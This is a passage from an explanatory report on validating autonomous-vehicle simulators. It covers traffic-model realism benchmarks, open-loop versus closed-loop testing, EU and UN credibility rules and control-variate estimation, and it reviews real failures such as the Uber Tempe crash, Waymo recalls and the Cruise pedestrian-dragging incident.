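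| Traffic model | Method | Realism score (2025 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| SMART | Next-movement prediction | 0.7814 |
| SMART with CAT-K | Further training in closed loop | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1 | CAT-K and reinforcement learning | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | Diffusion model guided by predicted lidar data | 0.7865 |
| Logged driving | Copies of the real future | 0.8330 |

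The AutoWorld result comes from *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026), in which the top six models score within 0.002 of one another. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Simple rules do better than the constant-velocity row suggests. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 scale, compared with 0.819 for logged driving, and needed far less computing than learned models.

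Closed-loop training has brought only small gains in realism, and the result depends on the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues started with a SMART model that scored 0.7804 for realism on validation data. Training the model on that score raised it to 0.7830. Rewarding the model for avoiding collisions and staying on the road instead lowered the score to 0.7786, so a reward for safer driving doesn't necessarily make simulated traffic more realistic.

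*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows the same conflict. In self-play, simulated drivers learn by driving among copies of themselves. Self-play alone scored 0.68, and adding a little human data raised the score to 0.725. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 but collided more often.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

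Compounding errors also explain why open-loop scores are a poor guide to closed-loop driving performance. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues compared the errors of camera-based driving networks on recorded data with the networks' driving in the CARLA simulator. They found that two networks with the same error could drive very differently.

The *nuPlan* benchmark later provided a stronger example. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested a small network that ignored every other vehicle and predicted the human driver's path from the lane's centre line and the car's own motion. It scored 86 out of 100 in open loop, but only 54 in closed loop with reacting traffic. They also built a planner that briefly simulated several rule-based options and chose the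 best, which scored 42 in open loop and 92 in closed loop.

The reacting traffic in *nuPlan* follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The rule-based planner's options followed the same model, which may have given it an advantage. But the planner did just as well in replayed traffic, so the shared model can't explain the whole difference in performance.

Traffic models have a milder version of the problem. In the 2023 Sim Agents Challenge, the winning model's simulated paths were on average 3.86 metres from the recorded ones, while a rival's were 2.13 metres away, but the winner had the higher realism score, 0.645 against 0.608. Montali and colleagues found, though, that models tended to score better when the closest of their 32 simulated futures was near the recording. Ahmadi and colleagues trained directly for that closeness, but the realism score was almost unchanged.

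Newer open-loop tests are designed to include recovery from mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which extends the NAVSIM benchmark, uses Gaussian splatting to prepare images from positions near the recorded path. The driving system has to plan from these positions too, and the ones it would probably have reached count most towards its score. The results explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. That may be good enough to discard weak versions with less computation, though the closed-loop scores also came from a simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a system can fail on different inputs in the two kinds of test, so a high correlation between overall scores doesn't mean that an open-loop test finds the same faults.

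### What a high realism score leaves untested

Some of the score measures errors in the data. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes from the challenge's training data and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and an off-road event in 16.3%. The recordings show ordinary driving, so nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, such as bounding boxes that are slightly too large. A model that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road would score only 0.72, ranking 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise made a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road, so models that also hit it could score higher.

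Realistic traffic should include some human mistakes, so a perfect driver shouldn't necessarily get the top score. But learning to reproduce faulty bounding boxes doesn't make a traffic model more useful. The best models' scores are so close that their ranking may partly depend on how well they fit the faulty boxes.

The score is also insensitive to how badly a simulation goes wrong. When Cornelisse added one false collision to each of 32 copies of a recording, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed the score.

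Entrants don't have to simulate road users who arrive after the run begins, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked lorry. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) explains that models without new arrivals get inflated interaction scores because their roads gradually empty. The official score also covers only selected road users with long enough recordings, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a separate test of everyone who was moving.

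Each simulated person is a box with a position and a heading. A police officer waving traffic through a red light appears only as a pedestrian standing in a junction, and a driver's nod or a cyclist's raised arm doesn't appear at all. A model could get an excellent score without representing any of these signals, so the score isn't evidence that a car understands them.

The score also doesn't measure how people would react to a robot car that drives unusually. Entrants simulate Waymo's car as well as the other traffic, and they score higher when it moves as it did in the recording. A new driving system might hesitate or brake in ways that the traffic model wasn't trained on.

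Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this more directly on *nuPlan* by letting an outside planner drive the car. In AutoWorld's traffic, the rate of collisions between the car and other road users was 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. With an earlier traffic model, Nexus, the rates were 34.5% and 38.3%. AutoWorld's rates are much lower, but still much too high for ordinary traffic. They also don't show whether the planner or the simulated drivers caused the collisions, which someone testing a planner needs to know.

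### What behavior realism costs

The data for ordinary traffic are fairly cheap. Waymo's public motion dataset comes from 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for safety drivers, that is about $23,000 of driving time. The true cost was higher, because Waymo selected these recordings from a larger collection and needed vehicles, maps and software to label every road user's path. Automatic labelling saves much human work, but the false collisions show that its output still needs checking.

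Traffic models also take less training than sensor simulators. SMART's smallest version has 7 million parameters and reached nearly the top score after training only on Waymo's dataset, while *NVIDIA OmniDreams* used about 21,500 hours of driving. The difference in output is even larger. A traffic model can describe each road user with four numbers, so 128 of them need 512 numbers per time step, while one high-definition camera image has about two million pixels. AutoWorld loses some of this advantage because it also has to learn from lidar data and predict it.

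Scoring a traffic model takes a lot of computation. The challenge's test set has 44,920 scenes, and 32 futures of eight seconds for each add up to about 3,200 hours of simulated traffic. Pei and colleagues compared variants of their method on only 2% of the validation scenes to save computation.

Human judgement is expensive at scale because the cost of each judgement doesn't fall as the number grows. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a study in which ranking a single traffic simulation could take a person more than 40 seconds. At that speed, reviewing each of the dataset's 487,000 training scenes once would take about 5,400 hours and cost more than $200,000 at $40 an hour. Engineers also have to decide who caused each simulated collision. If one run in ten ended in a collision, a set of 13,000 scenarios would produce 1,300 collisions to review. At five minutes each, the review would take more than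 100 hours for every release.

A new city adds to all of these costs. A model of suburban Chandler's traffic, for example, would have been fitted to few scenes with crowds of pedestrians like San Francisco's. The safest approach is to record local driving, refit the model and check it again. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method intended to work without local recordings, but a tester would still need some to check whether the simulated traffic matched the city's.

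### Why rare behavior costs so much more

Ordinary driving is easy to imitate because every recording contains examples of it. In an hour of city traffic, hundreds of cars follow, stop and turn. Crashes are much rarer. At 25 mph, 574 hours of driving covers about 14,000 miles. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues used, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, a driver would have about a 6% chance of a crash over that distance. The sensors also record surrounding traffic, but even 50 times as much driving would yield only about three crashes.

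A fleet would have to drive about 25 million miles to record 100 crashes of its own at that rate. This would take a million hours, more than 1,700 times the 574 hours, and cost about $40 million in drivers' time. Police reports, dashboard cameras and other companies' recordings are much cheaper sources, but they often lack the exact positions and speeds that a traffic model needs. A company that already runs a large robotaxi service collects this data as it operates, while a newcomer has to obtain it before its first release.

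Developers can also deliberately make simulated drivers misbehave. Lu and colleagues built a model with separate controls for safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration, but its realism score was only 0.7145. In an early version, 76% of the road users stopped altogether when the researchers asked for lower speeds. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues instead steered one chosen vehicle towards the tested car and produced the intended collision in 42% of cases.

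Wang and colleagues describe another option, cognitive models, which simulate how a driver notices and interprets a situation. These can produce a distracted driver who brakes too late, even if the recordings contain none.

All of these methods can expose faults in the tested car. But to estimate a crash rate by importance sampling, testers also need to know how often real people behave like the simulated ones, and they need evidence that a real driver would continue the maneuver in the same way. Both require recordings of the rare behavior, and the developer was trying to do without those recordings.

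The realism score gives researchers little reason to collect data on rare events. If a model failed completely in one scene out of every 10,000, its average score would fall by less than 0.0001, about the gap between first and second place in the AutoWorld comparison. Such a model might fail, perhaps, because it has never learned what drivers do when an ambulance approaches from behind. A developer that needs to know how its car handles ambulances would learn more by collecting a few hundred real encounters with them than by improving its leaderboard rank.

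## Checking the simulator against reality

Recordings of a few hundred ambulances would let a developer check one narrow part of its traffic model. Before simulated results can support a safety claim, the developer has to check every part of the simulator that could change those results and document the checks in what is called a credibility assessment. This usually involves running some of the same tests in simulation and with a real car.

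### Four kinds of agreement

A simulated test can match a real one in four ways. The raw signals match if the simulated camera and lidar data resemble the real data. The vehicle motion matches if the simulated and real cars respond similarly to the same steering and brake commands. The system behavior matches if the driving software makes similar decisions in both tests, and the verdict matches if the car passes both or fails both.

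A simulator that agrees with reality at one level may not agree at the next. Suppose a real car travelling at 30 mph can brake at 8 m/s², while the simulated car has slightly better tyres and can brake at 8.5 m/s². The real car needs 11.2 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 10.6. Both stop in time for a pedestrian 15 metres away, but if she is 11 metres away, the simulated car stops just in time and the real one hits her.

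A simulator's verdicts can also match road results by accident. If its images are too clear and its brakes too weak, it might still give the right verdicts because the two errors cancel out. If engineers then corrected only the brakes, the simulator could start passing cars that would fail on the road.

Researchers rarely trace a simulation error all the way to the test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found that 76% try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Sensor data or perception is compared in 107 studies, and 34 measure safety outcomes such as collisions, but only eight report how often the car passed or a human had to take over. Of the 61 studies that use more than one family of measures, nine use at least three families, and three of those use all four. Even these three studies may not show that a sensor error changed the car's behavior and,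 as a result, the verdict.

According to the mapping, the evidence has to fit the claim. A developer searching for faults can accept some false alarms, but one deciding whether to release a car has much more to fear from a false pass. A second simulator can't replace real tests for either purpose, because both simulators may contain the same mistake.

### The same course in four kinds of test

The indoor experiment with a small model car, described earlier, shows how verdicts can differ. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a camera-based end-to-end system and a lidar-based modular system. Each had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. The researchers placed the obstacles in easy and then hard positions in one room, and repeated the test in a second room that the camera system had not seen in training. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or a lane departure.

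| System and course | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

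Across all six rows, the car failed 5 of 29 runs in software and 7 of 29 in reality. The simulator missed all seven real failures, and all five simulated failures were false alarms on a course that the real car completed every time. Comparing only the totals could therefore make the simulator seem more accurate than it was.

Putting the real car in the loop nearly eliminated errors in its motion. Over a three-second drive, the distance error fell from 0.87 metres to 0.01. But the camera system, which still steered by simulated images, failed every run on the hard course. The gap between its path and the real-world path grew slightly, from 3.25 metres to 3.55, on a track four metres wide.

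The researchers could isolate the cause for the lidar system by bypassing its perception software and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs on the hard course both in simulation and in reality, and the gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulator was therefore adequate for testing this planner on this course, but not for testing it together with the perception software.

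The simulated car also turned left much too sharply. Its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while the error on right turns was only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that someone had tuned the simulator on right turns. A simulator can fit the data used to tune it and still get the mirror image of the same manoeuvre wrong, so developers need to keep some real data out of the tuning and use it for the check.

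Mixed reality matched the number of failures in every row, but the samples were tiny. With four failures in eight runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the two sets of four failures may come from quite different rates.

### Rerunning passes as well as failures

Fremont and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with a full-size vehicle. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont's team specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with the real car. The track tests included both scenarios that had been safe in simulation and scenarios that had been unsafe.

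Rerunning simulated failures on the track can reveal false alarms, but finding false passes requires rerunning simulated passes too. Suppose a car passes 950 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and testers rerun the 50 failures and 20 randomly chosen passes. If the real car passes all 20, then by the zero-failure rule up to about one simulated pass in seven could still be wrong. Lowering that limit to one in 100 would take about 300 reruns of simulated passes without a failure.

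Testers can learn more from each rerun by choosing cases near the boundary between passing and failing, where a small error can reverse the verdict. But a smaller share of verdicts will probably hold there than in ordinary cases, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately. They also want researchers to publish how many cases passed in both simulation and reality, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in reality.

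### The credibility steps in European law

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to perform this kind of check if they use simulation to get a driverless vehicle approved. The table summarizes the main steps.

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Scope | Describe the simulation tools, the purpose of the tests, the assumptions and the known limits. Justify the accepted difference between simulation and reality. |
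| Criticality | Judge how seriously an error in the tool could hurt people and how much the tool influences the driving system. |
| Verification | Look for errors in the code, estimate numerical errors such as rounding, and vary the inputs to find out which matter most. |
| Validation | Compare simulated and real results on chosen measures, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment when braking starts. |
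| Uncertainty | Estimate the errors in the data, parameters and structure of the model, and calculate their effect on the results. Add a safety margin where necessary. |
| Records | Store every version used for approval, trace results to that version, and document the data and the team's training in a "simulation handbook". |

The uncertainty step can make a narrow pass inconclusive. If engineers know only that the car in the earlier example brakes at 8 m/s², give or take 0.3 m/s², its stopping distance from 30 mph could be anywhere from 10.8 to 11.7 metres. If the simulated car stops 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian, the real one might still hit them.

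Some steps leave the manufacturer much freedom. It can validate separate models of the vehicle, sensors and surroundings, the whole integrated simulator, or a combination, depending on the purpose. The indoor experiment shows why checking only the parts is risky. The approval authority can choose whether to run physical tests of the complete simulator, but it is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

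The authority can't approve a vehicle based on simulation alone, because it has to conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. Those tests are meant to check the vehicle, and they check the simulator only if someone repeats them in simulation and compares the results.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show, every year after the vehicle goes on sale, that the vehicle's safety in use is consistent with the earlier assessment. This can reveal that the simulator was easier than real driving, but only slowly for severe crashes.

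### What the United Nations adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both sets have the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which countries apply through their own national rules. China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted for it, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations (*ADS*, 2026). Nobody voted against it, and three countries abstained.

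The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. It isn't in force yet. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027.

Both require the manufacturer to present a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and to keep monitoring and reporting on the system once it is in use (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A late amendment to the global technical regulation, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, supplements the general requirement for credible virtual tools with a duty to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

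This duty closely resembles the first step of the European procedure, and the authorities have similar powers. In the draft that the law firm Sidley reviewed in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they evaluate whether each test environment is suitable and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The main difference is that the European regulation covers only certain uses, such as fixed routes and automated parking, while the UN rules are meant for automated driving systems in general.

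### Why the law gives no number

The European text sets no minimum correlation between simulator and reality, no minimum number of real-world comparisons and no size for the safety margin. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it. The UN rules also depend on the manufacturer's argument, the safety case, which Sidley calls the draft's "center of gravity".

Carmakers' and suppliers' associations welcomed the UN rules. According to the GlobalAutoRegs session record, they believe a safety case ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. There is also a good technical reason not to set a single limit on simulator error. An error of half a metre in stopping distance hardly matters when the car has ten metres to spare, but it can change the result when there are only 30 centimetres. The European regulation cites the wide variety of driving systems and simulators.

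The main drawback is that two manufacturers could accept very different errors for the same claim, and an authority would have no agreed standard for rejecting the larger error. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn the general aims into measurable criteria for particular claims, backed by experiments that show which errors are acceptable. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, is cautious more broadly. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it describes the rules as a beginning and says the true test will be experience on the road.

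The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and China has said its national version will contain more detailed provisions. Regulators could leave the tolerance open but standardize how to test it. For example, they could require a set number of paired tests on scenarios the developer hadn't used to tune the simulator, and limit the share of false passes.

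### How paired tests save real runs

Paired tests can show whether a simulator is good enough. They also let a developer combine simulated and real results into one estimate, which can be more precise than an estimate from the real results alone. Statisticians call this method control variates.

Suppose testers want to know how close a car comes, on average, to a pedestrian who steps into the road. They run n randomly chosen scenarios on a track and repeat the same scenarios in simulation. They then run N more scenarios of the same kind in simulation only. The estimate is:

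real average + β × (average of all simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs)

Here β is the slope of the line that best predicts the real results from the simulated ones. Suppose the car's closest distance averages 1.5 metres in 20 track runs, 1.8 metres in simulations of the same 20 scenarios, and 2 metres across all the simulated runs. The 20 scenarios are evidently a little harder than usual. If β is 0.9, the testers correct for this by adding 0.9 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.18 metres to the track average, which gives 1.68 metres.

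The simulator in this example puts the car 30 centimetres too far from the pedestrian, but the error affects both simulated averages and cancels out of the estimate. The simulator can be inaccurate as long as it shows which scenarios are harder and by how much.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between paired results, which is 1 if the simulator predicts the real differences perfectly and 0 if it is useless. If the real results have a variance of σ², the simulator can predict a share ρ² of it. The testers average that part over all n + N simulated runs. They can average the rest only over the n real ones. The variance of the estimate is therefore:

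σ²ρ² / (n + N) + σ²(1 − ρ²) / n = (σ² / n) × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

With no extra simulated runs, this is σ²/n, the variance of an ordinary average. As their number grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 − ρ². The table shows how many real runs, combined with simulation, would give the same precision as 100 real runs alone.

| Correlation | One extra simulated run per real run | Nine extra | Very many extra |
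|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 78 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 76 | 56 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 27 | 19 |

A correlation of 0.9 thus reduces the number of real runs needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%, however many simulations the testers add. These figures assume that the testers know the right slope, and estimating it from a small number of pairs adds some error.

Developers can also use the formula to estimate how much money a more realistic simulator would save. Assuming a staged track run costs $1,000, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 56 runs, or $56,000, each time they need an estimate this precise. A $20,000 tyre model that raised the correlation this much would pay for itself the first time. Better-looking images would save nothing unless they also raised the correlation.

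*Sim2Val*, a recent method for automated driving, uses paired measurements and control variates in this way to improve estimates of real-world performance. Lambertenghi and colleagues list it as one way to make use of an imperfect simulator, but stress that such methods depend on explicit assumptions and don't provide a general confidence score for simulation.

The method can also save few real runs. In the indoor experiment, the correlation between the software and real verdicts was about −0.26 over the 29 runs, because no course produced a failure in both. With a correlation that weak, even unlimited simulation would save only about 7% of the real runs. Rare failures are also difficult to study this way, because the paired tests will probably contain none. Testers can still apply the method to a quantity measured in every run, such as the closest distance to a pedestrian, but then they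 need separate evidence that this distance predicts crashes.

### What happens when the correlation changes

A correlation measured last year may not hold for this year's car. Suppose a team found a correlation of 0.9 and therefore runs only 19 track tests after a software update, using the old slope. It expects the resulting estimate to be as precise as one from 100 track tests alone. If the correlation has fallen to 0.5 and the results vary as much as before, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 21 track tests. If it has fallen to 0.3, the equivalent is only 15, so the team would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. The estimate would still be right on average, but the reported margin of error would be far too small. The team could detect the problem by recalculating the correlation from the new pairs, though 19 pairs give only a rough figure.

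A mismatch between the paired scenarios and the rest is worse, because it makes the estimate itself wrong. For example, the simulated car might stay 0.3 metres too far from pedestrians on dry roads and 1 metre too far in rain. If all the track tests are on dry roads, the testers will correct the rainy simulations by 0.3 metres instead of 1. The track tests therefore have to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) in the claim, or the developer has to narrow the claim.

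Conformal prediction, another method that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, has a similar weakness. It uses the errors in past pairs of simulated and real results to put a range around each new simulated result, wide enough to include the real result in, say, 90% of cases. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the past ones, and it applies to the average over many cases, so the real result could fall within the range almost every time in daylight but often fall outside it at night.

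Repeating every paired test after every update would cancel out much of the savings from simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest identifying which claims a change affects and collecting new pairs for those. New brakes, for instance, require new stopping tests but don't necessarily invalidate an earlier comparison of lidar signals. The effects of retraining an end-to-end driving system are harder to isolate, because the new version may respond to flaws in the simulated images that the old one ignored. No one has established how much testing this selective approach saves or how many wrong verdicts it would miss, so developers who use it should still rerun a random sample of the old pairs.

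## Where validation failed

In 2025, after Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, a software update led some of them to drive past stopped school buses. Part of what the earlier miles had seemed to show no longer held for the new software. Other driverless cars have failed because of a pedestrian the designers hadn't provided for, a pickup being towed, or a remote worker's wrong answer.

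Most public knowledge of these failures comes from accident investigations and recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it has usually changed the software or restricted the cars before filing the notice. Its notices describe each fault and remedy but not the tests the faulty software had passed, so outsiders can't tell whether a simulator misrepresented the situation or nobody had simulated it.

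### A pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, with an operator behind the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

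The software's label for her then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or moving along the next lane. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. Even without the pause, the car could not have reached full braking force before impact, because Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that this took 1.4 seconds.

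Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorized dummies on a closed course. But the software's designers had not included jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. The software could still predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

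The 50,000 trips also showed how the car performed with someone watching the road. This operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators, and supervisors rarely reviewed videos from the operator-facing cameras. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the failures are rare. A safety driver may therefore supervise a test car less well as the car improves.

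The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the operator's distraction and Uber's weak safety management, and doesn't mention simulation. After the crash, fairly simple simulations could test the situation. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph, though Volvo assumed perfect sensors. Uber found that its September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. That version included changes made after the crash, so the result shows that Uber had fixed a known fault, but it provides little evidence about other situations the designers might have left out.

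Uber removed the software's pause before braking and let braking build up four times as fast. It also changed the software to keep a person's earlier positions when their label changed and to consider jaywalking as a possible pedestrian goal. Uber put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away. By late 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

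### Barriers and floodwater

A developer can know about a hazard and still not handle it well enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. No one was injured. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024. It attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without saying which was more common. Waymo says a software release, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but it gives no figure.

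The flooded-road fault is easier to locate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Better simulated images would not have exposed this fault, because the perception software had already detected the danger. A crude test with a patch of road marked "flooded" could have exposed it if the testers counted slowing down without stopping as a failure.

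Waymo first responded by shrinking the operational design domain (ODD). On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May, covering 3,791 vehicles.

### Wrong predictions about other road users

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) blames a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The report calls such encounters exceptionally rare, and doesn't say whether Waymo's simulated traffic had ever included one. All 444 affected cars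 had new software by 12 January 2024.

A different gap in prediction preceded a much worse crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, involving a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned. A woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan in the lane beside the Cruise car. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it didn't check for possible collisions between other road users, so the car kept going.

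The Nissan's impact sent the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. The Cruise car would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment, but it began to brake only a fraction of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect software to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman replies that the car had enough information to recognize that danger was developing.

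The investigation did not cover safety engineering, and the public record doesn't show whether Cruise had tested a similar case. A traffic model in which simulated drivers never hit pedestrians could not have produced this case.

### What happened after the first impact

The Cruise car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its collision software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to get it out of the way of traffic after a crash. The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car.

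Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see what was happening, but the software had already started moving the car again without waiting for them.

Cruise's recall of 7 November 2023 concerned software that, as NHTSA summarizes it, could make the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. A collision-avoidance test can miss this fault because it can end at the first impact, when testers already know whether the car avoided the crash. To find the fault, they would have had to continue the simulation with a person under the car, where the lidar had a poor view. They wouldn't have needed an accurate model of how a body affects a wheel, because they mainly needed to see whether the car would move before anyone had checked that it was safe.

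Cruise's response failed too. Koopman found that the remote contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* summarizes the findings of the law firm that Cruise hired. The firm found that staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event at meetings with officials, but transmission problems made it hard or impossible for regulators to see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. It also found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead.

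On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. Testing the car could not have revealed the disclosure problems, but an incident drill with the remote contractors, the crisis team and the staff who dealt with regulators might have.

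### Failures that many cars shared

The zero-failure rule assumes that a failure in one mile doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The second collision with the towed pickup shows how a fleet can break this assumption. Both cars had the same fault and met the same object, so once the first had hit it, the second was likely to hit it too.

Freeway construction zones produced larger clusters of failures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five that did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Some may not have recognized the construction zone, and some may have given too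 much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software to recognize these zones better and slow down in them, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

A power cut across San Francisco in December 2025 caused another kind of shared failure, in which Waymo's cars froze in place en masse (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). The news site SFist reported at the time that, at intersections, the cars were seeking confirmation from remote staff. Waymo later declined to say whether it had simulated a mass power cut.

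A fleet can get stuck in this way even if every car works as designed. Suppose 30 remote workers each need 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 90 a minute. If only one car asks for help at a dark traffic light, it waits 20 seconds. Now suppose 600 cars are driving through the blackout, and each would reach another dark light after three minutes of driving. They would need 200 answers a minute, so the queue would grow until each car waited about three minutes and 40 seconds at every light. At any moment, about 330 of the 600 would be standing still. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a test of one car can't reveal the problem. Testers could find it with a simple model of the queue that includes no images or traffic.

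### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off. The agency knew of one incident at that point, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

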